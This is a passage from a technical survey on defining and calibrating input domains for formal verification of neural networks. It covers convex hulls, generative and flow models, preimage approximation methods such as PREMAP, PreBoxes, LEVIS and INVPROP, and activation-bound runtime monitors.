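If 60,000 points are spread evenly over a ball in 30 dimensions, their convex hull contains less than 0.006% of the ball, so the next point will almost certainly fall outside the hull.

Bárány and Füredi (1988), in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*, showed that with fewer than about 2^(n/2)/n points, the probability that none lies inside the hull of the others approaches 1 as the dimension n grows. For n = 100, that number is 11 trillion. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, also state that above this number a new point almost surely falls inside the hull. That cannot be right, because by the volume bound even 2^(0.9n) points leave nearly the whole ball uncovered. The error overstates how much hulls cover, so it doesn't weaken the paper's main argument.

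Real images are not spread evenly over a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also measured how many test images fall inside the hull of the training images. They used small patches and shrunken versions of images from three collections, and the share fell towards zero well before they reached the full number of pixels. They then replaced the pixels with features, the numbers that a trained network computes from an image in its later layers. The network had 512 features, and they picked some at random:

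| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The ImageNet hull used a million training images, twenty times as many as the other two.

Widening the hull to include all points within a calibrated distance of it could restore coverage, but the distance would have to be large. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* reports that, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, the farthest CIFAR-10 test image lies about 3,500 from the hull, while the two closest training images are only 701 apart. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a distance of 3,500 corresponds to a typical change of 63 brightness levels in each number. A hull widened enough to contain all the test images would therefore also contain training images with heavy noise added.

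### Does low-dimensional structure help?

The number of points a hull needs to cover new data depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, so having far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels does not by itself make images easier to cover. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with artificial data on a curve, which has only one degree of freedom, and the hull still needed exponentially more points as the curve bent through more dimensions. The pendulum is an extreme case, since a single angle determines its state but the hull of recorded states contains none of the new ones.

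Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that one should first flatten the curved structure. He trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs them, on the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of image classifiers. Compressing these to four or eight numbers preserved the classifiers' accuracy, and most test images fell inside the training hull in the compressed space. *Deep Learning Generalization* had found every CIFAR-10 test image outside the hull in a layer with 64 features, but the two results are compatible because those features had not been compressed this way.

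Compression can also make points appear to lie inside a hull when they are outside it in the original space. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a cube in many dimensions, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight common methods. Many corners then appeared to lie inside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot's check on accuracy guards against this to some extent, but it shows only that the compressed data keep the information required for classification. A property about the original image may depend on details that the autoencoder drops.

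He also doubted that hull membership is the right criterion, since closeness to individual training examples predicted correct classification better. For a precondition, though, coverage matters more than accuracy. If a hull leaves out nearly all future images, a proof over it is nearly irrelevant, even if the network classifies those images well.

### Shifts, correlated records and adversaries

A domain can have high coverage simply because it is too large, since the whole input space has a coverage of 1. The MNIST box covers at least 97.4% of future digits on average, but it also contains a huge number of noise images, and coverage does not indicate how many counterexamples will be off-domain.

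A fitted set can also have high overall coverage but cover one group poorly. For example, a box that misses 0.1% of all encounters between aircraft could miss 10% of an encounter type that makes up 1% of the total. Fitting and calibrating a separate domain for each type would fix this if every type has enough records.

All the bounds above fail if the distribution of inputs in operation differs from that during recording. Suppose someone logs the two sensors only in winter, when the temperature stays below 0.5. The bound for 1,000 readings is still 0.4%, but in summer most readings may fall outside the box. Hulsman lists methods that adapt conformal prediction to such shifts. Methods that reweight the old records require information about how much more or less common each kind of input has become, and they can't account for inputs that never appeared in the log.

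Correlated records cause a less visible error. Suppose the 10,000 records for the five-input network come from 100 encounters, each recorded once per second for 100 seconds. Successive records are similar, so they are not independent and the 0.1% bound does not apply. The box has 10 sides, so at most 10 of 101 encounters (the 100 in the log and a new one) can contain a record that fixes a side. If the encounters are independent, the probability that a new one leaves the box at some point is therefore at most 10/101, or 9.9%, which is a much weaker guarantee than 0.1%.

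The probabilities are irrelevant against an adversary, who can search for valid inputs outside D and submit only those. A runtime monitor that rejects every input outside D would block this attack, but it would also reject ordinary inputs at a rate equal to the share that D misses.

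## Domains defined by a learned density or generator

A convex hull of training photographs excludes nearly every new photograph, but a box around them includes noise. A generative model, a network trained to produce new data resembling its examples, may fit the data more closely. It usually turns a short list of random numbers, the latent variables z, into an image. Researchers have used such models to define the input domain D in two ways. Some put the generator in front of the network under test and prove the property for every z in a box. Others use a model that assigns each input x a probability density p(x) and take the level set {x : p(x) ≥ t} as the precondition.

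### A generator in front of the network

Suppose the generator M has d latent variables. The verifier receives the combined network N(M(z)) and searches for a violation with every latent variable between −c and c. The claimed domain is then

> D = {M(z) : z ∈ [−c, c]^d}.

Nobody has to describe this set in terms of pixels, and a verifier that accepts only boxes can still work with it. If the verifier finds a violation at z, the counterexample is the image M(z).

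In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) applied this to TaxiNet, the network that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centreline. Their generator takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two latent variables, and produces an 8-by-16-pixel image. The latent variables stand for whatever else changes the picture, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Attaching the generator to the network let them use the cell-based method that Julian and Kochenderfer had developed for collision avoidance. With it, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided the initial heading error is reasonably small. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and all the training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway.

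*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes this construction as the state of the art for controllers that use images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) uses it with four latent variables and 32-by-32-pixel images. The 2026 competition also has such a benchmark. According to Ladner and colleagues, its generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The latent variables may vary only within small ranges.

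### Counterexamples with and without a model of the data

Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, tested how much a generator improves counterexamples. They mostly used variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE's encoder compresses an image into latent variables, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. Only the decoder goes in front of the network being checked.

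Toledo and colleagues' first network classified small pictures of clothing. One of its 20 properties required that whenever the network recognises a sneaker, it ranks "sandal" above "shirt". The decoder had two latent variables, each limited to the range from −3 to 3, and a single hidden layer of 24 units. Decoders usually end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that keeps brightness between 0 and 1, but most of the verifiers could not handle one, so the team used a straight ramp made of ReLU units instead. This change does not weaken a proof, because D is defined as the set of images the modified decoder produces.

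They ran four attack methods and three verifiers, and scored each counterexample by how closely a larger VAE could reconstruct it. The median similarity was below 0.1 without the generator and above 0.6 with it. Without it, the attacks returned what looked like random noise, while many images found with it resembled boots, trousers or sandals. The score is a doubtful measure of realism, because counterexamples found with the generator tended to score higher than the median real test image. It is apparently higher for images that are easy for a VAE to reconstruct.

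With the generator, the verifier nnenum also proved 25 problems, whereas no verifier had proved any without it. There were only 20 properties, so the 25 must include repeated runs. These proofs cover a two-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional pixel space. Toledo and colleagues cautioned that further work is needed to establish whether such a generator represents the real data faithfully.

For a second network, which steers a drone from images of 200 by 200 pixels, they dropped the verifiers because the networks were too large. Without a generator, an attack found violations of all ten properties in every run. It found violations of six with a VAE in front of the network, and of two with a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator is trained to produce images that another network misclassifies as real. The attack may have missed some violations, but the difference suggests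 that the choice of generator strongly affects the verdict.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, placed an autoencoder g beside the network instead of in front of it. The verifier may choose any image, but the property applies only if g reconstructs that image closely:

> D = {x : ‖x − g(x)‖∞ ≤ ε}.

They required high confidence from classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs, and all 2,000 verification tasks of this type ended in a counterexample. They also ran the digit classifiers without the autoencoder. Those counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. The two examples they show from the search with the autoencoder are much more recognisable. The experiment supports using g for debugging, but it produced no proof on this domain.

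### The probability of a latent box

Training usually pushes the latent variables towards a standard Gaussian distribution, in which each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and all are independent. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of one such variable, the box has probability

> P(z ∈ [−c, c]^d) = (2Φ(c) − 1)^d.

| Latent variables | Box, c = 3 | Box, c = 5 | Ball of radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
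| 1 | 99.7% | 99.99994% | 99.99994% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 99.9999% | 99.9996% |
| 32 | 92% | 99.998% | 19% |
| 100 | 76% | 99.99% | practically 0% |
| 512 | 25% | 99.97% | practically 0% |

Toledo and colleagues wrote that a ball of radius 5 contains 99.99994% of the distribution, but this is true only for one latent variable. With 100 variables, a typical draw lies about 10 from the origin, so the ball contains almost none of them. The error matters less because their tools used boxes, and a box with c = 5 contains nearly all the probability even with 512 variables.

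The corners of a wide box lie c√d from the origin, while a typical draw lies at about √d. At c = 5, a verifier can use latent values five times as far from the origin as those typical of the generator's training, and the resulting images may look unlike anything in the data.

Computing limits can also force the region to be small. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) used generators that take a given image and vary one condition, such as brightness or fog. Within a latent radius of 0.5, they proved the classification of 89 out of 100 digits under brightness changes, but only 11 out of 100 photographs under fog and no digits under shear. Even with a single latent variable, that radius contains only 38% of the probability of a standard Gaussian.

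### Real inputs outside the generator's range

The formula gives the probability that a random latent draw falls in the box. It does not measure how well D covers real inputs, because a real input belongs to D only if the generator maps some z in the box exactly to it.

Suppose a generator for the two temperature sensors has learned that the readings are nearly equal and produces M(z) = (z, z), with z between 0 and 1. Its domain is the diagonal of the square, which contains the output of every latent draw. But the diagonal has no area, so its coverage is zero if valid readings are spread evenly over the strip |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.1. The network's output N = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is 0 everywhere on the diagonal. A verifier would therefore prove N ≤ 0 on this domain, although the property is false for half of the valid readings.

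The same thing happens whenever a ReLU generator has fewer latent variables than outputs, since its images then have zero volume in pixel space. Zero volume is a problem only when the generator is inexact. For the pendulum, the exact generator M(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ) produces every valid pair and no others. A ReLU generator produces straight segments, which meet the circle only at isolated points, so it misses nearly every real state by a small distance.

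The remedy is to add a tolerance r around the generated inputs:

> D = {M(z) + e : z ∈ [−c, c]^d, ‖e‖∞ ≤ r}.

For the sensors, r = 0.05 recovers the valid strip within the unit square, as in the earlier sensor model. Any larger r makes the true property N ≤ 0.1 unprovable. The autoencoder condition already includes a tolerance, ε. If g replaces both readings with their average, ε = 0.05 gives the same strip. For images, e adds one input per pixel, so the verifier benefits much less from having few latent variables.

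An engineer can set the tolerance r using held-out images. For each one, the engineer searches for the nearest generated image and records the distance. Split-conformal calibration then computes r from these distances. The search doesn't have to find the true nearest image, because overestimating the distances only makes D larger.

Katz, Corso and colleagues computed such distances for training images, so their results probably overstate how well the generator covers new images. They used the Euclidean distance, under which changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. Their results show that latent probability is a poor measure of coverage. They drew the latent variables uniformly between −1 and 1, but images near the edges of this range often had artefacts, so they narrowed it to ±0.8. This discarded 36% of the latent probability without noticeably reducing the share of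 training images close to a generated one.

One generator they tried had a more serious fault. It seemed to draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes, an example of mode collapse, in which a GAN leaves out whole kinds of data. A tolerance large enough to restore the missing dashes would have to let dark pixels turn white. If the same tolerance applies to every pixel, D includes images with white marks anywhere on the runway.

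Even without any tolerance, D can contain impossible inputs. A generator is continuous and a box is connected, so the generated set is also connected. If the real data form separate groups, a generator that reaches all of them must also produce inputs between them, much as a single convex hull contains the points between groups. Toledo and colleagues saw something similar when larger latent spaces gave more varied counterexamples, including a sandal that looked as if it were printed on a shirt.

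### Density level sets and VeriFlow

A flow model avoids the zero-volume problem because it has as many latent variables as the data have inputs. It is an invertible network F that turns latent values into data, and running it backwards gives the latent values z = F⁻¹(x) of any input. If p_B is the density of the latent distribution, the density of x is

> p(x) = p_B(z) / |det J(z)|,

where J is the matrix of F's partial derivatives. Its determinant measures how much F stretches volume near z. In most flows the stretching varies from place to place, so the level set {x : p(x) ≥ t} has no simple form in either space.

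Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, restrict the design so that a verifier can handle these sets:

1. An additive coupling layer splits its input into two parts, leaves the first unchanged, and adds a ReLU function of the first to the second. Subtracting the same function reverses the step, and the determinant is always 1.
2. Invertible linear layers mix the inputs between coupling layers. Each multiplies volume by a fixed amount.
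3. The latent density decreases with the sum |z₁| + … + |z_d|. The Laplace distribution has this form, with density proportional to exp(−|z₁| − … − |z_d|).

The determinant of the whole flow is then a constant k, so p(x) ≥ t exactly when p_B(z) ≥ kt. By the third condition, this means that the sum of absolute values is at most some radius r, which linear constraints can express. The level set is therefore

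> D = {F(z) : |z₁| + … + |z_d| ≤ r},

and the verifier can analyse N(F(z)) as it would with any other generator in front. The radius follows from the desired probability q, as the q-quantile of the sum. A Gaussian would give a Euclidean ball instead, which linear constraints cannot describe exactly.

A small flow for the two sensors shows the effect:

> x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5z₁, x₂ = x₁ + 0.1z₂.

With r = 1, D is a diamond with corners at (0, 0), (0.5, 0.6), (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.4). Every point in it is valid, and x₁ − x₂ = −0.1z₂ never exceeds 0.1, so N ≤ 0.1 is provable. But the diamond contains only 53% of the valid strip. A larger r would cover more of the strip but also include invalid points, unless training makes the flow fit the strip's shape.

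Abu Zaid and colleagues trained one flow per digit on images reduced to 10 by 10 pixels. They used the solver Marabou to check whether a classifier is always confident when it recognises a 7 or an 8. The counterexamples were noise when Marabou searched all possible images, but they resembled the digits when it searched only the level set with probability 1%, which is the densest set that contains 1% of the flow's distribution.

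They also proved that classifiers with up to 15 layers label every image in part of the 1% set for zeros as a 0. They used only part of the set because the verifier ERAN could not represent all of it with the shapes it uses. Both tools needed only seconds in this test. On one larger region, Marabou reached its 200-second limit, while ERAN finished within 20 milliseconds. Even a proof for the full 1% set would cover, by the flow's estimate, only one zero in a hundred.

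### Extreme points of a level set

The 1% set should contain the most typical images, but Abu Zaid and colleagues found that solvers tend to return extreme points in it, which often produce images unlike the data. This happens because of the geometry of high dimensions. With 100 Laplace variables of scale 1, the sum of absolute values is usually close to 100, and the 1% set contains the points where this sum is at most about 78. One such point has one variable equal to 78 and all the others equal to 0. The largest variable in a random draw is typically only about 5, so training gives the flow practically no information about this point, even though its density is high.

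Covering more of the distribution makes the set much larger. Raising q from 1% to 99% increases the radius from 78 to 125, which multiplies the volume by about 10²⁰.

Abu Zaid and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing a latent distribution in which the sum does not grow with the number of variables. The sum's median is 2.7, and the 1% set has a radius of 0.85. The samples improved, but Abu Zaid and colleagues still consider calibrating level sets an open problem. An image can have high density without being realistic, which also weakens density scores used as runtime detectors.

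The radius r can be chosen by split-conformal calibration instead of from the theoretical distribution. One runs held-out images backwards through the flow, sums the absolute latent values of each image, and calibrates r on these sums.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) fits a mixture of Gaussians to the output of an encoder instead of to the pixels, and derives a certified accuracy for a classifier built on the mixture. Its closed-form formula for how far an input may safely change holds only if the encoder's output follows the mixture exactly.

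### More realistic generators and harder proofs

A more realistic generator usually needs more layers, and the verifier has to analyse all of them along with the network under test. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) measured the effect on a face classifier, using 100 queries that tested whether flipping the head changes the result. Each query covered a straight path in latent space between the encodings of two images. With a small decoder, the verifier proved 61 queries. With a much deeper decoder, whose images were closer to real photographs by a standard measure, it proved none and left 58 undecided.

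Hanspal and Lomuscio's alternative attaches an invertible layer to values inside the classifier and defines the latent set there. The verifier then analyses only the inverse of that layer and the last part of the classifier. In one version, it proved 99 of the 100 queries in 0.4 seconds each. But the proofs are about sets of internal values, some of which may not correspond to any image. When they decoded the counterexamples for faces into pictures, only 34% were still misclassified. A short search near each of the others found a picture that was.

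### Tracing a failure to the generator or the network

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of this kind depends on the quality of the generator, but they argue that someone can inspect a counterexample and tell which model failed. If the image is a plausible foggy photograph, the classifier is at fault, but if it is a smear that no camera would record, the generator needs more training data in that region.

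Inspecting counterexamples cannot reveal valid inputs that D leaves out. Hanspal and Lomuscio point out that if a decoder cannot reproduce variations in an attribute, verification may wrongly suggest that the attribute does not affect the network. For example, if a decoder generates every face without glasses, any classifier would appear robust to glasses.

Finding such omissions requires real images from outside both models' training data. Xie and colleagues also recommend training the specification's model on different data from that used for the network under test, preferably with a different architecture. If both were trained only on images of dry runways, the proof may succeed even though the aircraft would run off a wet runway.

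## Computing the inputs on which a property holds

Physical ranges, rules, fitted hulls and generators all fix the claimed domain D before the verifier starts. One can instead fix the postcondition, compute the inputs on which the network satisfies it, and then count how many of the data points are among them.

### Inner and outer approximations

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it. For the two-sensor network N = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the postcondition N ≤ 0.2, the preimage within the unit square is the region where x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.2. This region covers 68% of the square. It contains every valid pair of readings because valid readings differ by at most 0.1.

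Computing the exact set of inputs is rarely feasible for larger networks. A ReLU network is linear on each of many small regions. An exact method has to examine these regions one by one, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of units. In *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an exact method took about 53 minutes on a network with two inputs and 20 hidden units. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that listing all the inputs on which the property holds is #P-hard, so the problem probably has no efficient exact algorithm.

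Researchers therefore compute an inner or outer approximation of the preimage. An inner approximation contains only inputs proved to satisfy the postcondition, but it may omit some that do. An outer approximation contains every input that satisfies the postcondition, but it may include some that don't. Only an inner approximation can serve as D, but an outer one is still useful because every input outside it violates the postcondition. Removing an outer approximation of the violating inputs from the input space leaves an inner approximation of the satisfying ones, and removing an inner approximation leaves an outer one.

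### How PREMAP builds an inner approximation

PREMAP starts from a box of inputs and a postcondition made of linear inequalities on the outputs, and produces a set of polytopes that do not overlap:

1. Write each inequality as g(x) ≥ 0. If the network has to rank class 1 above class 2, for instance, g is the difference between their scores.
2. Use bound propagation to find a linear function that never exceeds g on the box. Wherever this function is at least 0, g is too. The resulting inequalities and the sides of the box define a polytope inside the preimage.
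3. Adjust the free parameters of the bounds to make the polytope larger, using random points to estimate its volume.
4. Among all the parts of the box so far, choose the one with the most missing volume. The estimate comes from random points that satisfy the postcondition but lie outside the polytope.
5. Cut that part in two, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on each half. A cut either halves the range of one input, chosen for the expected gain in volume, or separates the inputs that activate a particular ReLU unit from those that do not.
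6. Stop when the polytopes fill a target share of the preimage's estimated volume, or after a maximum number of cuts.

The random points only guide the search. Every polytope comes from proved bounds, so a user can stop the procedure at any time and keep the polytopes found so far.

For the two sensors, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1 on the unit square, and the linear upper bound on N is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. This bound is at most 0.2 where x₁ − x₂ ≤ −0.6, a triangle of area 0.08. Cutting the square at x₁ = 0.5 improves the condition to x₁ − x₂ ≤ −0.4 in the left half and x₁ − x₂ ≤ −0.2 in the right half, for a total area of 0.22. More area is missing in the left half, so the next cut is made there, at x₂ = 0.5, and raises the total to 0.375.

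The polytopes now fill 55% of the preimage but contain less than 3% of the valid strip. Before the last cut, they contained none of it. The bounds first succeed far from the preimage's edge at x₁ − x₂ = 0.2, and the valid readings lie close to that edge. (Cutting on the network's only ReLU unit would have produced the whole preimage in one step, but networks with hundreds of units need many such cuts.)

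### Sizes, times and coverage

The table gives some of the inner approximations that Zhang and colleagues computed. VCAS is the collision-avoidance system that advises climbs and descents. The last three rows concern changes to an image of a handwritten digit.

| Task | Polytopes | Time | Share of preimage volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of four parking areas (average) | 4 | 1.1 s | 94.5% |
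| VCAS (average of nine networks) | 15 | 10.8 s | 90.8% |
| Moon lander, narrow speed range | 18 | 14.5 s | 75.4% |
| Moon lander, speed range four times as wide | 97 | 76.2 s | 75.1% |
| Digit, every pixel changed by up to 0.09 | 563 | 365.6 s | 75.1% |
| Digit, any change to a 7-by-7 corner | 7 | 6.2 s | 86.1% |
| Digit, any change to an 8-by-7 corner | 954 | 676.7 s | 21.4% |

With seven more pixels in the corner patch, the limit on cuts was reached while most of the preimage was still missing. The exact method took almost two hours for VCAS and returned 131 polytopes on average.

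The approach is most useful where an ordinary verifier returns "violated" or no result. For one digit with changes of up to 0.04 per pixel, α,β-CROWN stopped without a result after 267 seconds. PREMAP took three seconds to find two polytopes that contained every point sampled from the ball. This does not prove that the property holds on the whole ball, because a sample can easily miss a small gap in 784 dimensions.

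Zhang and colleagues also used the polytopes to prove that a property holds on at least a given share of a domain. In one VCAS scenario, the intruder is below the ownship and descending while the ownship climbs, so the right advisory is clear-of-conflict. PREMAP took 5.6 seconds to prove that the network gives this advisory on 90.8% of the domain's volume. The other 9.2% might be encounters that never happen, or it might include the common ones where the aircraft have only just passed each other's altitude.

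### Boxes found by guessing and checking

Polytopes with many faces are hard to read, so *Synthesizing Boxes Preconditions for Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and Chen, 2024) uses boxes instead. Its tool, PreBoxes, divides the domain into small boxes and runs the network on points along the edges of each. It drops any box where it finds a violation, merges neighbouring boxes that remain, and sends the merged boxes to a verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the tool can cut the box around it and try again. Only the verifier needs to analyse the network's internals, so the method also works for networks with units other than ReLU and for postconditions that contain "or".

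Property 7 of ACAS Xu forbids strong turns over the whole operating range, and Reluplex had neither proved nor refuted it on the network it applies to. PreBoxes ran with the same postcondition on two other ACAS Xu networks, for up to an hour each. The input boxes on which it proved the postcondition covered 40.2% of the preimage's volume for one network and 7.6% for the other. Across all the postconditions tested on the full operating range, coverage ranged from 0.8% to 46.9%.

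The effect of letting more inputs vary is clearest in a network that estimates how many records a database query will return. PreBoxes covered 70.1% of the preimage in 151 seconds when four inputs could vary, but only 55.2% in 1,776 seconds when six could.

Liu and colleagues compared PreBoxes with an earlier version of PREMAP on a controller that balances a pole on a cart. On a small domain, PREMAP covered 75.2% of one preimage and PreBoxes covered 60.2% in about the same time. On a domain 401,280 times as large, PREMAP had found nothing after 35 minutes because its linear bounds were too loose, while PreBoxes covered 80.5% in 21 seconds. But the large domain allows the cart's speed and the pole's rotation to reach 100, compared with 1 in the small domain. Only 0.01% of the large domain's volume has both values between −1 and 1, so a method could cover 80.5% of the preimage without covering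 any states from the small domain.

Marzari and colleagues save more time by omitting the verifier. Their method accepts a box if 3,500 random points in it all satisfy the postcondition, and otherwise splits it. With 99.9% confidence, the postcondition fails on at most 0.5% of the volume of each accepted box. They tested one ACAS Xu network on property 2, which requires that clear-of-conflict never get the worst score. In 27 seconds, the method returned 2,462 boxes covering 97.5% of the property's input box. Plain sampling estimated that the postcondition holds on 99.25% of the input box. A verdict of "violated" would not show how small the violating region is. The returned boxes are not proved, so a verifier would have to check each one before it could become part of D.

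### Balls that reach the nearest violation

*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from an input known to satisfy the postcondition and searches for the nearest input that violates it. Every input closer to the starting point than this violation satisfies the postcondition, so the property holds throughout the ball that stops just short of it. An exact search encodes the ReLU units with binary variables. A faster version first solves a continuous problem, then uses binary variables only for the units that the solution leaves unclear. On networks with 894 units, the faster version took 1.34 seconds for a digit and 5.96 seconds for a small photograph, compared with 10.48 and 17.47 seconds for the exact search.

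The faster version is guaranteed to find the nearest violation only if the other units keep the on or off state that the first stage assigned to them. Otherwise, it may return a violation that is too far away, and the ball will then contain a closer one. The measured gap was at most 0.004, which is small, but most of the balls found for digits had a radius below 0.07, so an ordinary verifier should check the finished ball.

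One variant, LEVIS-α, enlarges the ball by moving its centre to the average of violations found in several directions. Another, LEVIS-β, collects many balls by placing each new centre near the edge of an earlier ball. The new centres satisfy the postcondition but may be far from real data.

The two-sensor network shows how much this matters. For N ≤ 0.2, the table compares several proved regions by their area and by the share of valid readings they contain, if these are spread evenly over the strip:

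| Region | Area | Share of preimage | Share of valid readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact preimage | 0.68 | 100% | 100% |
| Polytopes after two cuts | 0.375 | 55% | 3% |
| Largest box: x₁ ≤ 0.6, x₂ ≥ 0.4 | 0.36 | 53% | 21% |
| Box x₁ ≤ 0.2 | 0.20 | 29% | 18% |
| Ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.5) | 0.04 | 6% | 16% |

The ball has a ninth of the largest box's area but contains three quarters as many valid readings, because its centre is a valid reading. The largest box is also a ball, with radius 0.3, but its centre is (0.3, 0.7), which the sensors never report.

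### INVPROP and unfamiliar inputs

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, a method that computes outer approximations of the preimage, the set of inputs that satisfy an output constraint. For a chosen direction c, INVPROP proves a lower bound on c·x over all x in the preimage, so the preimage lies on one side of a hyperplane. Repeating this for many directions encloses the preimage in a polytope.

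The bounds are tight only if the method also uses the output constraint to bound values inside the network. Kotha and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1), with x between −2 and 2 and the output between 1 and 1.02. The input constraint alone limits the value entering the first unit to between −2 and 2, and the output constraint alone implies only that it is at most 1.02. Together, they restrict it to between 0 and 0.01. INVPROP therefore passes over all the layers repeatedly, using each improved bound to tighten the others.

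On a control problem, the method computed a region containing all the states from which a system reaches an obstacle ten steps later. The region's volume was 1.46 times that of the true set, compared with 4,021 times for the best earlier method.

The same technique can test whether a classifier recognises unfamiliar inputs. Kotha and colleagues trained a network on two clusters of points in a plane, with a third output for inputs that belong to neither. They trained the third output on random points far from both clusters. They then computed a region containing every input for which either cluster's score is higher than the third score. The network is certain to flag every input outside this region as unfamiliar.

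With 40 straight edges, the enclosure had 4.39 times the area of the true set and took 3.8 seconds to compute. An exact solver reduced the ratio to 1.47 but took 26 minutes, so most of the excess area came from loose bounds and the rest from enclosing a non-convex set in a convex one. Dividing the plane into quadrants addressed both problems and gave a ratio of 1.14 in 12 seconds.

This test covers two dimensions. Kotha and colleagues expect the method to work best with simple boxes when the network has many inputs, because more complicated shapes need too many directions. The time needed to refine every layer grows with the square of the network's depth.

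### Are DeepInfer's conditions proofs?

In program verification, the weakest precondition of a program is the largest set of starting states from which it is certain to end in a state that satisfies the postcondition. For a neural network, this set is the preimage of the outputs that satisfy the postcondition. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) uses the term more loosely. Its tool, DeepInfer, works backwards from the requirement that the output be at least 0.95 and derives a separate condition on each input column.

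At each layer, this requires undoing a multiplication by a weight matrix W, which usually has no inverse. DeepInfer uses a pseudo-inverse, which gives the least-squares solution of an equation, and applies it to inequalities. For the two sensors, W = (1, −1) and its pseudo-inverse is (0.5, −0.5). The requirement x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.2 then turns into

> x₁ ≤ 0.1 and x₂ ≤ −0.1.

The derived conditions are not sufficient for the postcondition, because the point (0, −1) meets both but its difference of 1 violates the postcondition. They are not necessary either, because the valid reading (0.5, 0.5) meets neither but its difference of 0 satisfies the postcondition. A limit on a difference does not limit either term, and multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The conditions therefore cannot replace a verifier's proof.

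DeepInfer uses these conditions to judge whether a network's prediction is likely to be correct, not to prove it. It counts how often validation records break the condition on each column and uses the average count as a threshold. For new data, it compares the number of columns above the threshold with the number below, and labels the prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on 29 networks and four tabular datasets, including data on diabetes patients and credit applicants. The number of broken conditions had a correlation of 0.88 with the number of wrong predictions.

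They also report a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.84 for identifying correct predictions, compared with 0.59 and 0.52 for an earlier tool. High scores are easier to reach here because most predictions are correct to begin with. The network in their introductory example is 77% accurate, so labelling all of its predictions correct would give a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.87. The conditions may still be a useful warning sign, and checking them takes a fraction of a second, but the evidence for them is statistical.

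### From the computed region to the inputs in operation

The volume of a proved region is a poor guide to its coverage. An engineer can estimate coverage by finding the share of recorded inputs that fall inside the region. These inputs should not come from the network's training data, because the region depends on the network, which depends on that data.

Counting the records in the exact preimage would add nothing to ordinary testing, since a record belongs to the preimage exactly when the network's output for it passes. A computed region is useful because an engineer can compare it with the intended operating conditions. If the region contains all of them, the proof covers them. Otherwise, the engineer can examine the omitted conditions for a fault or a bound that is too loose.

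Without that comparison, the result is as circular as an ODD that contains only the conditions in which a system meets its requirements. A worse network has a smaller preimage. For the stricter postcondition N ≤ 0.05, the two-sensor network's preimage fills 55% of the unit square. If this preimage were used as D, the property would hold on all of D, even though the network fails on about 24% of valid readings. A runtime monitor could reject those readings, but a backup system would then have to handle them.

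## Bounding internal activations and monitoring the bounds

Most of the claimed domains so far are sets of inputs defined at the input layer. A verifier can instead start partway through the network, with bounds on the activations, which are the values the neurons take for a given input. A runtime monitor then checks whether each input's activations stay within those bounds.

### Starting the proof at a late layer

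*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) proposed this method for networks that turn a camera image directly into driving advice. Verifying such a network over the obvious domain, all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, always produced counterexamples that experts rejected, such as images without texture, because nothing like them appears on a road. These networks can also have millions of neurons, too many for a verifier to analyse.

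The method avoids both problems by leaving the early layers out of the proof:

1. Choose a layer close to the output. Let f stand for all layers up to this one and h for the rest, so that N(x) = h(f(x)).
2. Run the network on the training data and record the value of every neuron in the chosen layer.
3. Enclose the recorded values in a polytope S. The simplest choice is a range for each neuron, for example from −0.1 to 0.6.
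4. Prove that h(v) satisfies the postcondition for every v in S.
5. In operation, check whether f(x) lies in S for each input x, and raise an alarm if it does not.

The claimed domain is therefore

> D = {x : f(x) ∈ S}.

This is the preimage of S under the early layers. To check whether an input belongs to it, we only need to run the network and compare the activations with their bounds, without computing the preimage itself.

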